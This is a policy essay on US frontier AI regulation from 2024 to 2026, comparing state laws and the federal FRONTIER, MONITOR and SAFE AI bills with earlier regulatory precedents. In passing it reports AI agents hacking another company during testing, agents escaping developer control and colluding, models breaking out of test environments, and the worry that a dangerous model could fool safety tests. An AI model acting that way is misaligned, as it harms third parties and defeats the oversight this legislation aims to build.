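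In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, largely because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical until after Congress reformed the law in June 2016. Before the reform, Congress had added sections on asbestos in schools, radon and lead, but had left the law's core unchanged for 40 years. The reform dropped the requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" adequate restriction, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals.

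States helped bring about the reform. The 1976 law left them fairly free to regulate where the federal agency had not acted, and several passed their own chemical laws in the 2000s. This gave manufacturers who disliked complying with different rules in each state a reason to want a working federal law. In return, Congress limited what states could do in future.

### Clauses that leave room to tighten

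| Feature | Montreal Protocol | Cigarette law | Toxic Substances Control Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Expert assessment in 1990 and at least every four years | Yearly reports to Congress, with no duty to act | No regular review of existing chemicals |
| Who can tighten | The member countries, by vote | Only Congress, for warnings on packs | The agency, with a very heavy burden of proof |
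| Stricter rules by others | Allowed | Barred on packs, and in advertisements until 1969 | Largely allowed until the agency acted |
| Reporting | Yearly production and trade figures from each country | Reports by agencies, none by companies | Some company reports, but little required testing |

Three cases cannot prove that these features made the difference. A small number of companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes, while a cigarette company had no safe product to switch to. Kelsey also notes that many of the factors that seem to explain success on ozone were present in the climate negotiations, which achieved much less. Kelsey's explanation is that industry interests changed early enough on ozone to make each stricter agreement easier. A review clause is therefore most useful when somebody at the review will want a stricter rule. But it can also provide a chance to act on a shift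 in interests or evidence, as the cigarette law's expiry date did.

**Scheduled review** works better when the rule tightens by default. Under the 1987 ozone treaty, the final cut to 50 percent would take effect unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. An AI law could similarly begin with reporting and add outside testing after three years unless the legislature votes against it. California's yearly review of its definitions is weaker because legislators can ignore the recommendations.

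**Authority to tighten** a rule has to be usable. Members of the Montreal Protocol could make further cuts without a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote if the majority represented at least half of consumption. The cuts bound every member, including those that voted against them, normally six months after formal notice. The US Environmental Protection Agency also had authority on paper to restrict chemicals, but its burden of proof was so heavy that one lost case more or less ended its attempts to use it. A drafter can test a proposed power by asking what evidence an agency would need to use it on one of today's models, and whether anyone could produce that evidence.

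**Allowing stricter rules by others** takes only a sentence in the text of the rule. The ozone treaty let any country "take more stringent measures", so governments that wanted to go further did not have to wait. If a national law can pass only if it preempts state laws, an expiry date limits the damage, especially if lawmakers expect better information by then.

**Reporting duties** give reviewers the data that the other clauses depend on. Countries in the ozone agreement reported their production, imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals each year, and expert panels met before each assessment. An AI rule might similarly require reports on test results, serious incidents and computing power in use, sent to an agency that must publish what it learns.

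A company that expects a weak law to become a strong one will fight it nearly as hard as the strong one, so these clauses could stop the weak law from passing. Companies may also put off investing if they can't tell what the rule will require in three years. A fixed schedule, like the treaty's, reduces this second problem because companies can plan for the later steps. If opponents would accept the weak law only without any such clause, they may expect it to block a stronger one.

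### Where advocates should spend their effort

Most people who want strict limits on AI would probably take a weak law over none. They disagree more about how much time and money to spend on getting a weak law passed. MichaelDickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, is glad when weak laws pass but would put additional effort into strong ones.

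Whether a weak rule leads to a stronger one matters mainly because the weak rule would do little to prevent the worst outcome directly. An AI capable of killing everyone could probably fool a safety test, and a rule that could shut down a dangerous model would be far stronger than anything legislators have passed. Time may also be short. If superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years, a two-year campaign for a reporting requirement would use up much of the time left.

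The post nevertheless describes several ways weak rules could help. Published test results and whistleblower protection could reveal frightening AI behavior before a disaster, and governments might respond by pausing AI. A standards body would settle who oversees the companies if a later law required oversight. Requiring companies to publish safety plans would help less, because most leading companies already publish them. MichaelDickens is unsure whether weak laws make politicians more open to strong ones, having found examples for and against. Even where a strong law followed a weak one, growing public concern could have caused both.

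Supporting a weak law does not always make a stronger one less likely. In the post, MichaelDickens backs California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because neither was competing with another bill, and a public statement has little downside for an organization beyond the risk of confusing people about what it wants. Salib takes a similar view and is puzzled that writers who fear AI disasters so often oppose the specific bills on offer. California is a less clear case, though, because SB 53 came a year after the governor vetoed the stronger SB 1047, and some legislators may have felt that passing SB 53 settled the matter.

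The opposing case is that strong rules need things that only earlier rules can build. If Congress voted for a ban tomorrow, officials would need a list of large data centers, inspectors who understood them and an agreed way to recognize a dangerous model. MichaelDickens partly agrees, since a ban would require some way to monitor developers or their hardware. Carpenter and Ezell's view that regulators will have to learn by experimenting with weaker rules also supports this case, as does Winter and Bullock's plan to spend heavily on preparation. Without such preparation, a strong rule can be unusable, as when Congress granted a broad power in the 1976 chemicals law but the agency lacked the evidence to use it.

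The choice depends partly on whether the main obstacle is political will or capacity. Advocates should work on winning votes if governments could run a strict regime but won't vote for one, and on staff, tests and monitoring if governments would vote for one after a disaster but couldn't run it. Political will can change within weeks, as it did after the poisonings of 1937, but training inspectors takes years however worried people are, which is a good reason to start building capacity early. Starting early helps little if dangerous systems arrive before the inspectors are ready, but a strong law that depends on those inspectors would also fail then.

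This argument supports some weak rules much more than others. A duty to publish a safety plan leaves a later regulator with only documents, while a duty to notify the government before large training runs leaves that regulator with a register of who is building what, which almost any stricter rule would need. MichaelDickens is unsure what advance notice would achieve on its own but agrees that limits on training would require it.

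Some weak rules could make a ban harder to get. The post calls export controls on AI chips close to a free win, because they slow AI development abroad and few groups oppose them. A reader replied that the controls make countries less willing to cooperate on AI. An international ban would need China's consent, so its campaigners should probably ask how Chinese officials see the controls before counting them as a step toward a ban.

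## The method applied to American frontier AI law, 2024 to 2026

Political will and government capacity have changed in the United States since 2024, so its frontier AI laws are a good case for working through every step of the method. The ideal is to require approval before dangerous models are released, following the drug regulation model that Carpenter and Ezell described.

### What stood in the way in 2024

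Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed an independent licensing body in a framework they published in September 2023. But anyone trying to enact the idea in 2024 would have faced several obstacles at once.

Nobody had a test that could show a general-purpose model was safe, and the government had few people who could judge the evidence. The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was less than a year old and had a budget of about $10 million. It had access to unreleased models only through voluntary agreements with companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Congress showed little interest in going further. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published an AI policy roadmap that recommended billions of dollars for research but no licensing.

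The first obstacle to licensing was political, because an agency needs a law before it can hire anyone. Even with enough votes to pass that law, licensing would still have lacked the necessary test.

### California's first attempt

With SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener tried to keep as much of the ideal as a state could manage. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

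The central provision would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. This kept the idea that someone must decide before release whether a model is safe enough, but the developer would have made that decision, and a court would have judged it only if the attorney general sued.

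Wiener had already given up some of the ideal to get that far. In August 2024 legislators removed provisions that would have created a state agency for frontier models and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They also limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The criticism is fair, since training compute is a poor proxy for danger. But SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, used the same compute threshold and applied most of its duties only to companies with large revenues, so it depended even more on size. The weight of the duties probably mattered more to the outcome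 than which models were covered, because SB 53 did not expose companies to lawsuits over whether they should have released a product.

### What survived in the state laws

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act as finally amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 |
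| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
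| In force | Never | Never in this form | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The maximum fines shrank. For a model with $100 million in training compute, SB 1047's percentage-based fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's original amounts. For a $1 billion model, California's would have been ten times as high. New York's final fines are a tenth of its original ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

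SB 53 also dropped the yearly audits and the shutdown requirement, leaving a system built around publication. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Because SB 53 relies on publication throughout, it is more coherent than SB 1047 would have been with its ban deleted. It also puts the duties on developers, which avoids the problem of a floor that applies only to the companies adapting their models.

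New York took a similar path. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the bill that Salib defended, in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They passed the amendments early in 2026. The act's main additions to California's rules are the new office and the shorter reporting deadline. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with required transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That reasonably explains why the three states ended up with similar laws, but not why they left out the parts of SB 1047 that would also have adapted well, such as outside audits.

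### What the state laws have shown so far

Evidence on compliance is limited, partly because of how legislators designed the laws. Under SB 53, companies report incidents to the state in confidence, and the state will publish its first anonymous summary in 2027, so legislators could not look up the reports in 2026 to see whether the reporting duty was working. New York's law had not taken effect by December 2026.

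One early dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to their own plans. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own document, and a company that can clarify its plan after a dispute begins is not tightly bound by it. If officials wrote minimum contents for these plans, companies would have less room to do this.

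By September, safety groups were unimpressed with what transparency had achieved. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that lawmakers could not tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. These groups campaign for stricter laws, so they had reason to describe the existing ones as inadequate. But OpenAI's agents did hack another company seven months after SB 53 took effect, and the law gave no official the power to stop the testing in which it happened.

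### Congress tries to stop the states

In 2025 the federal government mainly tried to block state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators first tried tying the ban to federal money for broadband, then removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters also failed to attach a ban to the yearly defense bill. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

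Bullock dates the change in approach to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The June executive order on voluntary review followed, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft the same week. They wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that whether AI would be governed was no longer in question.

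### The first FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced part of that draft on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin among the five original cosponsors. Their summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), presents uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The duties depend on the developer's size over the previous three years:

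| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each release, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published safety framework that it must follow, a yearly outside audit, registration, and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use |
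| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed private organization, with a report at least every six months |

A company could pass its audit but fail the licensed organization's assessment. The auditor checks only whether the company follows its framework, while the licensed organization judges whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

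However, failing the assessment would have limited consequences. The U.S. House text sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, or for late or misleading reports, but no fine for failing. A company told that its safeguards were inadequate would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The assessor would then send the company an opinion on whether the plan was enough, and the company would have to pass that opinion on to the government. The company would choose and pay the assessor. To discourage leniency, an assessor could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. Assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may bring more firms into the business but gives them one less reason to be strict.

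The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, renewable only with a new written finding each time. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days and later challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, including distilled models that compute thresholds miss.

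Under the ideal rule, licensing, a company has to show that its model is safe enough and get approval before putting it on the market. The emergency power instead requires the Secretary to show that a model is dangerous, so the model can be released if the Secretary does nothing. But the emergency power also covers development and internal use, so an order could have stopped the testing in which OpenAI's agents did their damage.

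The bill would also have made these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, as it did against Fable 5 in June. Companies would have gained predictable procedures, but the public might have lost protection from serious dangers that were not yet imminent, because the Secretary would have had to wait or find another legal ground.

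Some drafting choices would have weakened the bill over time. Officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation but not lower them, so they could not respond as more efficient training let powerful models fall below the compute threshold. The size tests also required a company to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a well-funded company with no sales would have had only the lightest duties.

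### A gap between two sets of rules

The preemption clause in H.R. 9925 was narrower than the June draft's three-year ban but had no end date. It would have stopped states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Their attorneys general could also enforce much of the federal act.

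The meaning of "new" is unclear here. The word might cover only later laws, sparing California's existing one, or every obligation the federal act does not contain. A court would have to decide, and companies would have a strong reason to argue for the second reading.

Under that reading, the timing would have been a serious flaw. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits, and the government would have up to 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For up to a year, a state could not enforce its own rule on safety frameworks, and the federal rule would not yet apply. A few words tying preemption to the start of the matching federal duty would fix this.

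Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it preempts state rules, because a patchwork has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. State frontier AI laws so far provide only weak evidence for this worry. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's before anyone had to comply with it, and California's SB 53 lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Stricter state laws could still diverge, and a legislator has to weigh that risk against losing states' chance to try new rules.

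By October, the fear that a weak federal law would block a stronger one extended to a proposal from Anthropic, a company that has often supported regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considered it much weaker than H.R. 9925 and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. If that is right, the draft would be worse than doing nothing, even without counting its effect on later laws.

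### Three proposals in December

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | A power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
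| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding federal standards, and a power to block unacceptably dangerous models |

Trahan's revision is the least demanding. It also lost its Republican partner, Obernolte, who is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new bill.

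Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls for oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. Of the three, the act comes closest to the ideal from 2024 because it would require approval before a model's release. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing into law what the Trump administration already does. The administration's reviews are formally voluntary, but the Fable 5 case showed companies that the government could force a model off the market. A license would therefore add less control than it seems to, but it would make it clearer who decides and on what grounds.

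The SAFE AI Act would not require a license but may be stricter overall. Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could limit the growth of models' capabilities or of the resources companies put into development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No earlier American bill had directly addressed the danger of such research.

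Before publishing the draft, the sponsors released an outline in which they promised civil penalties, an emergency power for serious and immediate dangers, and federal rules that would be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, wanted room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

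The difference between MONITOR's license and SAFE's power to block matters most if the new regulator is short of staff. An overworked licensing office delays every model, including harmless ones, and companies will lobby for more staff or lower standards. An overworked office with only a power to block lets models through unless someone spots a problem in time. SAFE therefore depends more on having many good evaluators, which may be why its sponsors would place them inside the companies.

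None of these proposals was close to becoming law. The Congress in which they appeared ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. The proposals are best read as opening positions for the next Congress, in which Democrats will have the majority.

### Why the politics moved

A Senate licensing bill does not by itself show that much had changed since 2024. In September 2025, before OpenAI's agents hacked anyone, Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a bipartisan licensing bill that would have required advanced AI systems to satisfy a federal program before going on the market. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Energy Department would have run the program, with outside evaluations and testers trying to make models misbehave. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence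 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) also presents the program as a way to collect evidence for later regulation.

In 2025 the president and the House were trying to stop states from regulating AI. By December 2026 all three leading proposals gave the government power to block a model, and none overrode stronger state laws. Several plausible explanations account for different parts of this change.

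The 2026 incidents have the most direct evidence behind them, because sponsors cite them. On the day Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). SB 1047 had contained a similar duty two years earlier. Baeza Garcia linked the new bill to the attack and reported that it would also let the government shut down risky models (*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, Schiff described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Jacobs made the same point in November about models that break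 out of test environments.

Politicians tend to cite whatever will persuade people, though, and Schiff also wrote that he had heard warnings about AI for years. The incidents cannot explain the June draft, which came before the July attack. They also cannot explain the end of preemption on their own, since H.R. 9925 still contained preemption after the attack. They are a more plausible explanation for the new powers to halt models quickly and to test them before internal use.

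**The midterm elections** on November 3 probably improved the bills' chances more than they changed their contents. Democrats won control of Congress from January, which would explain why Trahan could introduce a version without Obernolte and without preemption. But the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had already asked Congress to preserve state laws. The outline of the SAFE AI Act came out 16 days after the election, and its sponsors had probably been negotiating it since before the vote. Its Republican sponsor also supports leaving room for the states.

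The federal bill H.R. 9925 clearly draws on earlier state laws. It defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and nearly the same list of ways a model could cause the harm. Its quarterly summaries of internal risk also follow California's law, and its registration requirement resembles one in New York's amended act. This is good evidence that state laws worked as a stepping stone for transparency duties. They also gave companies and Republicans a reason to want a federal law, much as state chemical laws did before 2016. But neither California nor New York requires approval before release, so their laws cannot have supplied the idea of licensing.

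Bullock's explanation, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, best fits the change at the White House because that change began before the incidents and the election. Those abilities would also have strengthened all the other explanations, because more capable models make accidents and public concern more likely. Hashim and colleagues' publication, Transformer, reports a poll in which voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. In the same series, Moran urges fellow Republicans to answer those worries with safeguards.

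Separating these causes would require tracking how each bill's text changed between the summer and December and whether those changes followed particular events. Without that, it is reasonable to credit state laws with much of the transparency layer and the incidents with some of the emergency powers, and to leave the end of preemption partly unexplained.

### Is the SAFE AI Act right to wait 18 months?

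The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is improving. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, no American state had a frontier AI law. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, most of it would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. An administration that disliked the law could then staff it badly or ask Congress to postpone it before companies had complied with anything.

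There is still good reason to wait for some of it, because political constraints have eased since 2024 but knowledge has advanced much less. The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 review of OpenAI's proposed federal framework found that the most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Binding safety standards have the same problem. If evaluators had to apply them next month, whatever tests were available would probably become law.

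Suppose the full act would do 10 units of good a year from month 18. If Congress instead started the standards at month 6, they would do only 4 units in the extra year because the tests would be immature. Companies would then adapt to these early standards and defend them, so the act would do 9 units a year afterwards instead of 10.

| How far ahead Congress looks | Gain from the extra year | Later loss from weaker standards | Net effect of hurrying |
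|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| 5 years | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 years | 4 | 8.5 | −4.5 |

Hurrying is better if Congress looks less than five and a half years ahead. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect dangerous AI within a few years find the delay much harder to accept than people who expect it later. If regulators could easily replace early standards, hurrying would be better however far ahead Congress looked.

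But the choice need not apply to the whole act. Incident reports, registration and published safety frameworks do not depend on new tests. California's requirements took effect about three months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the largest companies already comply with that law. H.R. 9925 allowed 180 days for a federal reporting system. Evaluators could also start with the few largest developers and expand as the agency hires. Limits on the growth of capabilities may take longer than 18 months, because someone first has to find a reliable way to measure that growth.

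Early reports matter especially because the power to halt a dangerous model is the only one that would start immediately, and the Secretary can't use it well without knowing which models are dangerous. During the 18 months, that knowledge would come from voluntary reviews, whistleblowers and the press, while the companies' confidential incident reports would go to state officials in California and New York. The halting power is part of the ideal regulation, but it achieves much less without reporting, because a Secretary with little evidence is more likely to stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Starting the federal reporting duty on the same day as the halting power, or as soon afterwards as the agency can receive reports, would add little work for companies because they already prepare similar reports for the states.

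Even the present schedule looks acceptable compared with doing nothing, because state laws would stay in force during the wait and states could tighten them. The same 18-month wait combined with the preemption in H.R. 9925 would have been much worse. The main risk is that Congress and the states would treat the problem as solved once the act passed. A state about to require audits, for example, might wait to see the federal ones. Despite that risk, a legislator who cannot get the schedule changed should probably still vote for the act, while one who can should ask for the reporting duties to come first. There is still time for changes because the text is a discussion draft, and when the outline appeared, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input from experts.
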